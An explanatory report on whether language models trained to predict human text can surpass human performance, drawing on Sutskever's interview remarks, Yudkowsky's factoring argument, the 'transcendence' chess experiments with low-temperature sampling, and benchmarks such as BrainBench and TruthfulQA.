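# Can a Model Trained to Predict Human Text Surpass Humans?

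## The argument and the terms it uses

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word. It learns to do this from a very large amount of text, most of it written by people. In March 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Patel suggested that this kind of training might let a model match human performance but not surpass it. Sutskever disagreed. He replied that if the model is capable enough, you can ask it what a person with "great insight, wisdom, and capability" would do, and there is a good chance that it will work out the answer even if no such person exists.

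In their short exchange, Patel didn't say which humans he had in mind, and Sutskever gave only a rough idea of how far a model might surpass them. Both positions depend on how these models learn and how people use them, so this report explains that first.

### Predicting text one token at a time

Language models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Next-token prediction means training a model to assign high probability to the token that comes next in existing text. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate it with the sentence "So long and thanks for all the fish". Their toy model has a vocabulary of four words. Given "So long and thanks for", it assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To write, a program draws one of these words at random, weighted by the probabilities.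 If it draws "all", it adds that word to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, where "the" now has the highest probability, 0.77. The program can write a sentence or a book by repeating this process.

During training there is nothing to draw, because the real text already contains the answer. The training procedure looks up the probability that the model gave to the real next token and computes a penalty from it, the cross-entropy loss:

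L = (1/T) × Σ −log p(wₜ₊₁ | w₁, …, wₜ)

Here w₁, w₂ and so on are the tokens of the text, p is the model's probability for the token that came next, and the sum runs over all T positions. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.82 for "all", which had probability 0.44, and 0.26 for "the", which had probability 0.77, for an average of 0.54. If the text had instead read "thanks for that", the loss for "that" alone would have been 2.53. After each batch of text, the procedure adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside the network, often billions of them) to reduce the loss slightly. The next prediction always starts from the real text, even when the model gave a different token a higher probability.

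A model minimises this loss by matching the frequencies in the data. Suppose that 60 per cent of the texts that open in a certain way continue with one word and 40 per cent with another. A model that assigns these words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 has an average loss of 0.67. A model that assigns 0.9 to the more common word and 0.1 to the other has an average loss of 0.98, because its loss is high in the 40 per cent of cases where the less common word appears. The loss does not depend on which word is true or wise, so if four in ten writers make a mistake at that point, the ideal predictor gives the mistake a probability of 0.4.

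A model trained only to predict text is called a base model. Companies then put it through post-training, which turns it into an assistant or a problem-solver. Jurafsky and Martin describe two stages. The first trains the model on instructions paired with good responses, and the second trains it on pairs of answers in which one has been marked as better, usually by people. The second stage often uses reinforcement learning, which makes a model's own outputs more likely when they score well, so an argument about copying human text doesn't directly apply to it. Patel's question and Sutskever's answer were both about prediction, and the base model is the clearest example of it.

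People steer a model with a prompt, the text they place before the continuation. A base model has no separate channel for requests. If the prompt is "Q: Who wrote the book 'The Origin of Species'? A:", the most likely next token is "Charles", followed by "Darwin", because that is how such a text would go on. The text so far narrows down what the model predicts, which is called conditioning. Sutskever's question about the person of great insight would be a prompt of the same kind.

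The last term is temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the program draws a token. The model computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, and the program makes each token's probability proportional to exp(score/τ), where τ is the temperature. At τ = 1 the model's probabilities stay as they are. In the textbook's example, lowering τ to 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59. Lowering it to 0.1 raises that probability to 0.95, and the probabilities of "your" and "that" fall almost to zero. When τ is close to zero, the program takes the most probable token every time. Temperature is set after training and doesn't change the model, so the same model can write quite differently, and perhaps better or worse, at different temperatures.

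### The ceiling argument

These terms let us state Patel's worry fairly precisely. Training pushes a model's probabilities towards the frequencies in human text. A model that matched those frequencies exactly would write as people do, mistakes included, so its proofs and legal advice would be only as good as people's.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, turn this into a short proof. Imagine k experts who answer questions, where an expert is just anyone who contributes to the data. Each question goes to one of them at random, and the model trains on an unlimited supply of the answers. The model with the lowest possible cross-entropy loss is then the plain average of the experts:

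f(y | x) = (1/k) × [f₁(y | x) + … + fₖ(y | x)]

where fᵢ(y | x) is the probability that expert i gives answer y to question x. Now score the answers in any way you like. The model's expected score is the average of the experts' expected scores, and an average can't be larger than the largest number that went into it. If three experts get 80, 60 and 40 per cent of the questions right, the perfect imitator gets 60.

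That is a stricter limit than Patel suggested. Here the imitator ends up in the middle of its sources rather than matching the best of them, and more data of the same kind wouldn't help.

Some theory supports the idea that real training can come near a perfect imitator. In *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, Cao and Vempala (2025) prove that next-token prediction, which looks only one step ahead, can produce imitation over long stretches. Their result is for recurrent neural networks, an older design than the one behind today's chatbots. Suppose a document from the same source as the training data is cut off somewhere and the trained model continues it. For any length k, no testing procedure of bounded size that examines the next k tokens can tell the model's continuation from the real one. The size of the network needed grows only polynomially with k, however long the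 documents are.

The result also supports the ceiling argument, because a marking scheme is a kind of test. If the model's answers earned clearly higher marks than the human ones, the marks would distinguish the model from the humans. Cao and Vempala's theorem rules that out for any marking scheme within the size limit.

I take it that few people would dispute the mathematics.

Zhang and colleagues' proof assumes that the model is sampled at temperature 1 and that every expert is equally likely to answer every question, so that lawyers write no more about law than anyone else. The proof does not hold without both assumptions. Cao and Vempala's guarantee covers the openings of documents like those in the training data. It gives almost no assurance about a prompt that hardly anyone would write, and a request for the thoughts of someone wiser than any living person may well be such a prompt.

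According to *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025), mainstream language models have become much more accurate than people at predicting the next word. The paper attributes this to their better long-term memory for training examples and better short-term memory for the words just read. This doesn't settle the dispute, because a model can predict people's behavior well without performing well itself. A model that predicted every blunder of a weak chess player would have a very low loss, but if it played the moves it predicted, it would play weak chess.

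### Sutskever's reply

Patel asked the obvious follow-up question: where would the model get its insight into what this exceptional person would do? From the data of ordinary people, Sutskever answered. Predicting the next token well enough means understanding the reality that produced it, and what produces human text is people, who have thoughts, feelings, ideas and ways of doing things. A model could deduce all of that from prediction and then guess what somebody with a new set of characteristics would do. Laid out in steps, the argument has four premises:

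1. A model that predicts text well enough has inferred the traits of the people behind the text.
2. A prompt can combine traits in a way that no real author does.
3. The model can work out what a person with that combination would write.
4. The result can be better than what any real author would have written.

Sutskever had defended something like the first premise before. In *What, if anything, do AIs understand?*, an October 2022 episode of the Clearer Thinking podcast, he gave the example of a detective novel. On the last page the detective is about to name the culprit, and the next word is the name. He argued that a system that can narrow the name down to two or three suspects must have understood something significant about the book. That seems right, but the premise requires a model to predict "well enough", and nobody can tell from a loss figure whether a model does. Sutskever partly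 conceded this when he told Patel that the link between next-word accuracy and reasoning ability is "complicated".

The second premise is easy to satisfy, since anyone can type such a prompt. The argument depends mostly on the third, where the reply conflates two ideas. One is a new mixture of traits that real people have, such as one writer's patience and another's knowledge of chemistry. The data contain examples of each trait, and the model has to combine them. The other is a trait stronger than in any example, since Sutskever also spoke of an imaginary person with "far greater mental ability than the rest of us". The model would have to extrapolate to produce that, and success with mixtures would be only weak evidence that it can. Sutskever qualified his claim, saying the method should work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

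A sceptic can also question the effect of a prompt that describes an exceptionally wise person. When a text introduces such a person, an ordinary author has usually invented both the person and their words. A faithful predictor might therefore continue with an ordinary author's idea of wisdom, and so remain limited to human ability. For Sutskever's argument to work, the model must use what it has learned about people, as well as how people write about sages.

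The fourth premise doesn't follow from the third without a further assumption. Insight can't supply the result of an experiment that nobody has run, so on some questions even a perfect simulation of a wiser person would do no better than anyone else. But Sutskever was answering the claim that prediction *cannot* surpass human performance. To rebut it, he needs only some questions on which better thinking about the available facts gives a better answer, and it would be odd if there were none.

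Five months before the conversation with Patel, Sutskever had sounded more cautious. On Clearer Thinking he described the abilities of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, as a "reflection and interpolation" of the things people do in online text. He also considered whether a much larger model of the same type, with more data but no other change, could beat the world chess champion. He said it probably could not, unless someone had uploaded a lot of very good chess data. This is hard to reconcile fully with his reply to Patel, since a model that can work out what a wiser person would say might also be expected to work out what a stronger chess player would move. The two views are compatible if extrapolation works for some traits and soon fails for others, but that leaves open which traits are which. In a second interview, in November 2025, Sutskever and Patel discussed why humans generalise better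 than models.

### Four standards for surpassing humans

"Human performance" can mean at least four things, and a model can pass one standard while failing another.

The lowest standard is the average author, and a model passes it by doing better than a typical contributor to its training text. The second is the best author on each task, so the model must beat the leading cryptographer at cryptography and the leading lawyer at law. The third is the best single author across all tasks. The model must beat every individual's overall result, but it may lose to each specialist in that specialist's own field. The fourth is anything a human could produce, and a model passes it only with work that no person could have produced, even with plenty of time and the same sources.

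Some invented scores show how much the first three can differ. The subjects come from *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which points out that a chatbot can discuss cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky with equal competence.

| | Cryptography | International law | Dostoevsky | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographer | 90 | 30 | 0 | 40 |
| Lawyer | 30 | 90 | 60 | 60 |
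| Literary critic | 30 | 30 | 90 | 50 |
| Average author | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Model | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

The model beats the average author in every subject. It also beats the lawyer, the best single author, by 70 to 60 overall. But in each subject some author scores 90, so the model fails the second standard in all of them. Abreu and colleagues stress that a language model learns to mimic a group, not a person. This makes the third standard less demanding than it sounds, because no individual has had time to read everything the group has written.

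Sutskever described much the same split in 2022. He said that a model like GPT-3 could talk about nearly any topic and had a vocabulary no person could match, but that someone who studied one topic could still go deeper than GPT-3 did.

Researchers have mostly worked with the third standard. Zhang and colleagues say a model achieves transcendence when it scores higher on average, over a chosen set of test questions, than the best single source of its training data. This is the third standard when the questions cover many subjects, but the second when they all come from one subject, at least relative to the people in the data. A model trained only on beginners' writing could transcend them and still perform far worse than an expert. Transcendence also does not meet the fourth standard. Zhang and colleagues caution that the effect they study, the removal of errors, is not evidence that a model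 can find solutions beyond a human expert's ability.

Answers to the ceiling argument therefore depend on the standard. Under the conditions of Zhang and colleagues' proof, the perfect imitator exactly ties with the average author, so any improvement on plain imitation is enough to meet the first standard. The third standard requires more, though a model can meet it by knowing a fair amount about everything. Sutskever's imaginary person has to meet at least the second standard and, if "far greater mental ability than the rest of us" is read literally, the fourth as well.

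## Why predicting text can be harder than writing it

The ceiling argument depends on the assumption that human text can teach a model nothing beyond what its writers could do. In April 2023, soon after Patel's interview with Sutskever, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, challenged that assumption in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. He asked readers to imagine predicting each next word in all the text on the internet. He argued that the difficulty of this task isn't limited by the intelligence of the smartest person who wrote any of the text, because a predictor sometimes has to work out things that the writer never had to.

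### Factoring 8051

Yudkowsky's first example uses prime numbers, which have no divisors except 1 and themselves. He supposes that somewhere on the internet is a list in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes. A writer can make such a line by picking 83 and 97, multiplying them to get 8051, and typing "8051 = 83 × 97". A model that reads the line from left to right gets 8051 first and has to find its factors to predict what follows the equals sign.

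One way to factor 8051 is to divide it by each prime in turn until one works, which takes 23 divisions because 83 is the twenty-third prime. A quicker way is to notice that 8051 is 8100 − 49, or 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), or 83 × 97. Either way, the predictor needs a method for finding the factors that the writer could do without.

The training loss reflects this. If each number is a single token, a model that has learned only that a two-digit prime comes next might spread its probability evenly over the 21 two-digit primes. It would then give 83 a probability of 1/21, and its loss on that token would be 3.04. A model that can factor would have a loss close to zero. If the writer had put the same equation in the other order, "83 × 97 = 8051", a model could have predicted the last number by multiplying, which is easier than factoring.

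With larger primes the difference becomes enormous. A computer multiplies two primes of several hundred digits almost instantly, but recovering them from the product is so hard that much of cryptography relies on that difficulty. Yudkowsky gives a similar example with hashes, short codes that a program computes from a piece of text. Computing the code is easy, but a good hash function makes it impractical to recover the text from the code. Anyone can post a list of codes, each followed by its original text, but a model would have to crack the hash function to predict the texts.

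He did not expect GPT models to do any of this with primes of a significant size. His point was that there is no law that a predictor "only needs to be as intelligent as the generator".

### Text that records the world

Few web pages list prime factors, but much ordinary text also presents information in an order that makes it harder to predict than to write. In a scientific paper, the methods come before the results. The researchers wrote down the results after running the experiment, so they didn't have to predict them. A model has to predict the results from the methods, and if people could do that reliably, they wouldn't need to run the experiment. News reports are similar, since a journalist can describe a surprising event without having foreseen it.

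*The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, an essay from mid-2026, borrows an example from Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in which doctors write up cases of a new disease they don't understand. A patient who farms bats arrives with a cough and later develops a fever, and the doctors record both. A model can partly predict these records by learning that the words "cough" and "fever" tend to appear together. To predict the later entries more accurately, it would eventually need something like a theory of the disease, which the doctors don't have.

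Sutskever's detective novel is another example. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that the novelist need not have deduced who the murderer was. The novelist may have picked the murderer first and then planted the clues, but a reader has to work out who the murderer is from those clues.

Some text records the output of machines that surpass people. *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* gives the example of games between copies of Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human player. A person may have posted the games, but a model that predicted the moves perfectly would have to play like Stockfish. The essay suggests thinking of the whole universe as the author of the internet, with humans as the part that types.

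This doesn't affect Zhang and colleagues' proof, but it weakens the conclusion people draw from it. A perfect imitator still scores the average of its sources. But when a text reports an experiment, the experiment is one of those sources, and people's average ability doesn't limit its results.

Yudkowsky also notes that people often spend hours or days writing and revising a text, while a model has to predict each token of the finished version with a fixed number of computing steps.

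### What the replies dispute

Yudkowsky ended with a stronger claim, calling it a "naked mathematical truth" that predicting text is harder than being an actual human. Several replies objected that this compares two different kinds of thing. Being human is also an open-ended task, because there is always more to understand and predict. Scott Alexander makes a related point in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, drawing on predictive coding, a neuroscience theory that the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input. Perfectly predicting everything a person sees and hears would also take superhuman intelligence, yet people have only human intelligence.

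Yudkowsky accepted a narrower reading, that the training task keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human ability, and most of the critics agree. This is enough to refute the claim that a model *couldn't* learn more than the people who wrote its training text knew, but it doesn't show that any model will. One reply illustrates this with a version of rock paper scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, but if training produces a player that wins a third of its games, we can't infer how clever that player is from the difficulty of perfect play.

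*Arrows of Time for Large Language Models* (Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler, 2024) tested the prime-number case on 100 million generated examples, each containing two primes below 100,000 and their product. One model read the primes first, and an identical model read the same examples backwards, starting with the product. The forward model learned to multiply, though imperfectly, while the backward model barely learned to factor. Without the product, guessing the larger prime is about as uncertain as choosing among 7,900 equally likely numbers. Seeing the product reduced that only to about 4,500 for the backward model. When it was also given the larger prime, it predicted the smaller one almost perfectly, since that takes only division.

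In other cases, models do learn to infer what the source of the data never had to infer. Finzi and colleagues generated data with simple programs and hid part of each program's input from the models. In one experiment, the program produced a sequence of 512 symbols using a table of probabilities for which of eight symbols follows which. The program had the whole table, so it didn't have to estimate anything, but the models saw only part of it. They learned to use that part and to estimate the rest from the sequence, and their final loss matched the theoretical best for doing both.

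A second experiment made the inference hard. The program scrambled 32 binary digits with a rule that mathematicians believe is difficult to reverse, and hid some of the digits. Models could still reach the lowest possible loss, but the computing power they needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden digits, as one would expect if they had to test every possible combination. Ten hidden digits have 1,024 combinations, and thirty have more than a billion.

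So a model can learn a skill from the training task that the source of the text lacked, as long as the skill doesn't require too much computation. This supports Yudkowsky's general point, but it also suggests that a model is least likely to succeed on his examples of prime numbers and hashes.

Other text is impossible to predict, however intelligent the predictor. Yudkowsky imagines someone making up random words, and a mind that has heard the first few and gives the next one, "mongo", a probability of 20 per cent. A critic replied that such a mind is about as realistic as one that predicts lottery numbers. The mathematics of the loss separates the two parts of the problem:

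expected loss = H + D

H is the entropy of the text, which is the loss a predictor would have if it knew the true probabilities. D is the extra loss from errors in the model's probabilities. For a record of fair coin tosses, H is 0.69 per toss, and no predictor can get below that, however intelligent it is. Better thinking can reduce only D. Nobody knows exactly how large H is for human text, so nobody can tell from a model's loss how much it has left to learn.

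Another objection in the replies is that training can reduce the average loss far more by improving on easier text than by learning rare, difficult skills. Suppose that one token in a billion is the factor of a large number, and that learning to factor would reduce the loss by 20 at each of those tokens. The average loss would fall by 0.00000002. Reducing the loss by just 0.01 on one token in ten would lower the average by 0.001, which is 50,000 times as much. And if a hard passage appears many times, a model can memorise it instead. This objection is strong for lists of prime factors but weaker for medical records and scientific papers, which are much more common and in which the same knowledge helps with many predictions.

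### People against models at guessing the next token

Before Yudkowsky described his box, researchers had already tested people in a similar situation. For *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022), Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues built a website where players guessed the next token in random passages of web text, seeing the real one after each guess. Sixty people made 18,530 guesses and were right 29 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for GPT-3. A model with 125 million parameters, tiny even then, beat every player.

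Practice made little difference. Seven players made more than 500 guesses each, which took roughly five hours, and they still scored between 26 and 32 per cent. Some of the gap may have come from the unfamiliar way models divide text into tokens. The gap shrank considerably when the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words.

Models are trained to assign probabilities to possible next tokens, not just to guess the likeliest one, so a second game tested probabilities. The 54 players saw passages, each with two possible next tokens, one real and one generated by a small model, and estimated how likely each token was to be the real one. The researchers used 1,640 of these comparisons to estimate human perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 10 means being as uncertain as if ten tokens were equally likely. By this estimate, people did worse than the smallest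 version of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 117 million parameters. Shlegeris and colleagues treat the estimate cautiously because some players found the scoring confusing and people are bad at putting numbers on their uncertainty.

These models are now outdated, but the results still matter because the models wrote so badly. GPT-2 predicted text better than people could, even though the text it produced was less coherent than theirs. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs to find only one reasonable continuation, whereas a predictor has to weigh all of them. The predictor must also account for details that don't affect quality, such as which spelling an author prefers.

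Better memory may also explain part of the models' lead. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) cautions that a model that predicts well may still plan badly. The experiment therefore shows that models can predict text better than humans, but what they learn beyond the human level might be largely trivia.

### Predicting the results of experiments

Scientists have much more practice at predicting the results of experiments than at guessing the next word of a web page. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) compared neuroscientists with language models on a test called BrainBench. Each question paired the abstract of a 2023 *Journal of Neuroscience* paper with an altered version, in which a neuroscientist had changed the result but kept the background and methods. For example, "decreases" might become "increases",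 or two brain regions might swap roles. The test-taker had to pick the real abstract, so random guessing would score 50 per cent.

The researchers measured each model's perplexity on the two versions, rather than asking it a question, and counted the version with lower perplexity as its choice. On the 200 pairs that neuroscientists prepared, the models averaged 81.4 per cent accuracy and the 171 human experts averaged 63.4 per cent. Counting only the people who rated themselves in the top fifth for expertise on the topic raised the human score to 66.2 per cent.

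Base models also did better than the versions that developers had tuned for conversation, so the models' advantage over the neuroscientists came from predicting text, not from post-training. Luo and colleagues suspect that the tuning interferes with scientific inference.

The researchers checked whether the test papers had been in the models' training data. They found none of the usual statistical signs of memorisation, and the models did no better on papers from early 2023 than on later ones. They also trained a fairly small model from scratch on neuroscience papers, leaving out the test papers and all preprints (papers posted online before formal publication), and it too beat the experts.

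An altered summary might also contain awkward wording that a model could detect without knowing any neuroscience. But the models did much worse when they saw only the sentences with the changed results, so they must have been using the rest of the summary. This is good evidence that they weren't just detecting awkward wording within those sentences, though it doesn't completely rule out that they detected a mismatch in style between the altered sentences and the others.

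The models didn't seem to answer the questions the way the scientists did. Questions that were difficult for one model tended to be difficult for others, with a correlation of 0.75, but the correlation between models and people was only 0.15. A follow-up, *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), trained models on scientific text written backwards, and they also did very well. It concluded that language models are general pattern learners that don't need text to have the structure of human language. *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025) corrected some experimental errors in that work and repeated the test. Small models trained on neuroscience again matched or beat the experts, and the direction of the text made little difference.

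This suggests that the models succeed by combining many weak clues from a literature too large for anyone to read, rather than by imitating a neuroscientist's train of thought.

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a later and harder test, gave a less impressive result. It has 405 questions about experiments in physics, biology and chemistry, all from papers published after March 2025. Most questions asked for a written prediction or a number, and the rest were multiple choice. Fifteen models scored between 14 and 26 per cent, and specialists in the relevant fields scored about 20 per cent. The models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which are no longer the newest, so the scores roughly reflect what models could do at the end of 2025.

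The specialists were clearly better than the models at judging which questions they could answer. They were right about 5 per cent of the time on questions they considered impossible to answer without running the experiment, and about 80 per cent of the time on questions they considered very feasible. The models were right around 20 per cent of the time, however confident they said they were. In BrainBench, by contrast, the models were more often right when the difference in perplexity was larger. The two tests differ in too many ways to compare cleanly, but part of the explanation may be that BrainBench used the models' probabilities and *SciPredict* used what they wrote. Luo and colleagues had warned that asking a model for its judgement may be less reliable than measuring the probabilities directly.

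### From predicting to writing

A model can therefore be better than people at predicting and still, as the ceiling argument says, write just as they do.

A pupil who always forgets to carry when adding writes "27 + 15 = 32" and "38 + 24 = 52", then begins the next line with "46 + 37 =". The right answer is 83, but the most likely continuation is 73. Predicting it requires knowing how addition works, noticing which step is missing, and applying the faulty method to new numbers. That takes more understanding than the pupil has, but the model still writes 73 when it continues the exercise book, which doesn't help someone who wants correct sums. A weaker model that missed the pattern might write 83. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who plays a character's errors without being prone to them herself.

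Sometimes the right prompt is enough to bring out the extra ability. Without such a prompt, a perfect predictor might write a list of products and their prime factors, which anyone can make by multiplying. But if the user supplies a product whose factors nobody knows, the model has to continue with the correct factors. Likewise, a user could write the methods section of an experiment that nobody has run and let the model continue with the results. In these cases the text records a fact, so a perfect predictor would give an answer that no human could have given. For uncertain results, it would be better to read the model's probabilities than to sample. If the model gives a 70 per cent chance that a drug works, about three in ten sampled papers will report that it doesn't.

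Real models fall well short of this, and they don't always use what they have learned unless the prompt includes it. Sehwag and colleagues tested each model on the background facts behind their questions, and each got more than 70 per cent of them right. Most of the models still made better predictions when the prompt included the facts they had got right.

The trick with the prompt also depends on the right answer being in the text. For many questions, such as how to settle a legal dispute or whether a difficult proof is correct, the training text mostly contains people's attempts. A perfect predictor would reproduce those attempts with the usual rate of errors, even if it could internally distinguish good attempts from bad ones. Getting it to produce the good ones requires something more, such as sampling at a low temperature, a prompt that indicates a better author, or further training.

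## Averaging out the errors of many writers

Lowering the temperature is the easiest of these methods to try because it needs no special prompt or further training. It helps when the best answer is the most common one, but does harm when so many people make the same mistake that it is more common than the best answer.

Zhang and colleagues use a story to illustrate how averaging can help. Ben, who has never played chess, faces a decent player in an auditorium packed with weak players who want Ben to win. Before each of his turns, they all shout moves, and Ben plays the loudest one. Everyone in the audience blunders once or twice a game, but it is rare for most of them to blunder on the same turn, so Ben plays better than any of them would alone.

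### When a model can beat its best source

The formal definition of transcendence starts with a reward r(x, y) for giving answer y to question x, for example 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The score of any source or model f is its average reward over the test questions:

R(f) = average over x of Σ f(y | x) × r(x, y)

where the sum runs over all possible answers y. Let f₁ to fₖ be the sources, and let f̂ be the model that best predicts their pooled answers. The model transcends its sources when

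R(f̂) > max[R(f₁), …, R(fₖ)]

In this notation the ceiling argument takes one line, because R only multiplies probabilities by fixed rewards and adds them up:

R(f̂) = (1/k) × [R(f₁) + … + R(fₖ)] ≤ max[R(f₁), …, R(fₖ)]

At temperature 1 the model therefore ties with its best source only if all the sources are equally good, and otherwise it does worse.

This proof no longer applies when the temperature, τ, is lowered. The program then raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5 it squares every probability, and at 0.25 it takes the fourth power. Small probabilities shrink proportionally more than large ones, so the most common answer becomes more likely. The resulting distribution is no longer an average of the sources, and it can score higher than any of them.

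Zhang and colleagues prove that as the temperature approaches zero, all the probability goes to the most common answer, or is split equally if several answers tie. In effect, the sources vote on each question. A player who would choose a move 40 per cent of the time casts 0.4 of a vote for it, and the move with the most votes wins, even with less than half of them. A model can transcend its sources at low enough temperatures exactly when a player who always followed this vote would outscore the best source.

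### One position and two kinds of mistake

Suppose many players have faced the same chess position, playing the best move 40 per cent of the time and each of six different blunders 10 per cent of the time. A model trained on these games also finds the best move 40 per cent of the time at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares each probability, giving 0.16 for the best move and 0.01 for each blunder, and then rescales them to sum to 1. The best move's share rises to 0.16/0.22, or 73 per cent. At 0.25 it is 98 per cent. If each player had the same 40 per cent chance of finding the best move, the model at either lower temperature finds it more often than any of them.

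Now suppose the players make mistakes just as often, but always the same one, such as taking a pawn the opponent left as bait. The best move still has a probability of 0.4, but the mistake has 0.6, so lowering the temperature makes the model worse.

| Temperature | Best move, six different blunders | Best move, one shared blunder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 16% |

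The players are equally good in both columns. Abreu and colleagues therefore say that low temperature works as long as the experts' errors are uncorrelated. This condition is slightly stricter than necessary, because a few shared mistakes do no harm unless one becomes more common than the right answer.

The vote can be right even when every voter is usually wrong. Suppose two players each choose the correct move 40 per cent of the time, but otherwise the first chooses bad move A and the second chooses bad move B. Averaging their probabilities gives the correct move 0.4 and each bad move 0.3, so the correct move wins. Lowering the temperature on either player alone would make that player worse.

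Zhang and colleagues prove that a model can outperform even a single source, if that source knows the right answer but sometimes picks an option at random. For example, if a typist hits a random key one time in twenty, a model that learned the typist's habits perfectly would type without mistakes when sampled at a low temperature.

### Chess models trained on weak players

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained transformers (the type of network behind today's chatbots) with 50 million parameters on games from Lichess, a free chess site where the average player has a rating of around 1500. The site's records for January to October 2023 contain about a billion games, but each model trained only on those between players rated below a cap of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The games were lines of text such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and the models learned to predict the next character. They were not given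 the rules, a view of the board or the players' ratings. When a model played, it lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish set to three strengths. At a temperature of 0.001, the model capped at 1000 reached a rating of about 1450, and the model capped at 1300 reached about 1500. The first model was therefore about 450 points above the highest rating allowed in its training data. By the usual rating formula, it should score about 93 per cent against a player with that rating. At temperature 1, neither model beat its cap, as the proof predicts. The model capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap at any temperature.

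An earlier result inspired the study. Other researchers had trained Maia 1, a different kind of network, to imitate Lichess players rated between 1100 and 1200, and it also plays at around 1500.

The improvement came from a small number of positions. Zhang and colleagues used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each move. For the model capped at 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised that chance by only about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions. The model matched Stockfish's first choice only 30 per cent of the time, up from 23 per cent, but it avoided more of the blunders that lose games.

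Zhang and colleagues attribute the third model's failure to a lack of diversity in its data. They suggest that a player rated 1000 is something like a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, which a vote can remove, but that a 1500 player doesn't resemble a 2000 player in this way. In a sample of a million games from each dataset, they measured how much the players' moves varied in positions that had occurred more than 100 times. The moves varied most in the dataset capped at 1000 and least in the one capped at 1500.

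This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it. There are only three caps to compare, and the measure mostly covers openings and endgames, because nearly every position in the middle of a game occurs only once. All three models also finished at about 1500, which might be the limit for a network of this size playing without seeing the board. If so, the third model's limit would have little to do with its data.

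The theory also treats a move as a single choice, while these models chose one character at a time. Suppose a pawn move has a probability of 0.4 and three knight moves have 0.15 each. The pawn move is the most common, but the most likely first character is "N", for knight, at 0.45. At a temperature near zero, the model would therefore play a knight move. Similarly, a model producing ordinary writing can pick the wrong answer if people phrase the right one in many ways and the wrong one in a single stock phrase.

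Outside chess, Zhang and colleagues found that lower temperatures also improved several language models' scores on SQuAD, a reading test based on Wikipedia articles. This supports the idea that low temperature removes errors, but it isn't evidence of transcendence, because they didn't compare the models with the people who wrote the training text.

Zhang and colleagues caution that this is "just denoising of errors", not evidence of novel reasoning. Their caution makes sense because a vote on a single position can only choose a move that some players already make. Voting can achieve more over a whole game, since a weak player may never have played forty moves without a blunder, but each good move is still one that weak players often find.

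### Mistakes that many writers share

People who write about health or history often repeat the same false claims, whereas chess players' blunders may be fairly scattered. To test whether language models repeat such claims, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote *TruthfulQA*, a set of 817 questions in 38 categories that some people would answer wrongly because of a misconception. They call a false answer an "imitative falsehood" if it has a high probability given the training text, which means that a model that predicts such text well is likely to give it.

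The models answered at temperature zero, which amounts to choosing the token with the most votes at each step. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 answered "You smash a mirror." The largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. Across four sizes of GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, the share of true answers fell from 37 to 32, 24 and 20 per cent. The best result for any model was 58 per cent, with a prompt that asked for careful answers. A human participant with internet access scored 94 per cent.

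Lin and colleagues' explanation is that larger models learn the training text better, including its falsehoods. An answer's weight here depends on how often it appears in text rather than how many people believe it. People who write about broken mirrors often mention the superstition that they bring bad luck, whether or not they believe it, and hardly anyone writes that nothing will happen. So the most common answer in text may be one that most people would reject if asked.

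The researchers checked whether the wording of the questions was confusing the larger models. They changed a few words in each question to make it ordinary trivia. For example, a question about where fortune cookies came from became one about chocolate chip cookies. Larger models did better on these versions. On the original questions, larger models still did worse when sampled at temperature 1, which suggests that the decline came from what the models had learned and not just from the choice of temperature.

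The headline scores exaggerate the decline, partly because "I have no comment" counted as a true answer and the small models often gave answers with little content. Counting only answers that were both true and informative, the largest GPT-3 scored 18 per cent and the smallest 14 per cent. Lin and colleagues also chose 437 of the questions by testing a larger set on the largest GPT-3 and removing those it consistently got right, which lowered its score. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where no model could avoid answering, and the same decline appeared in the GPT-Neo/J models, which hadn't been used to filter the questions.

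### What happened to the TruthfulQA finding

Lin and colleagues had found that larger models were less truthful, but they soon added results for three newer models in which truthfulness rose again at the largest sizes. Two of the three, Anthropic's model and OpenAI's InstructGPT, had received extra training to make them better assistants. Without that training, Anthropic's model still became less truthful as its size increased. The third, Gopher, was trained on text that its developers had filtered more heavily for quality. Truthfulness rose so slowly with size that a straight line through the InstructGPT results reached only 48 per cent at 10²⁰ parameters, hundreds of millions of times the size of GPT-3.

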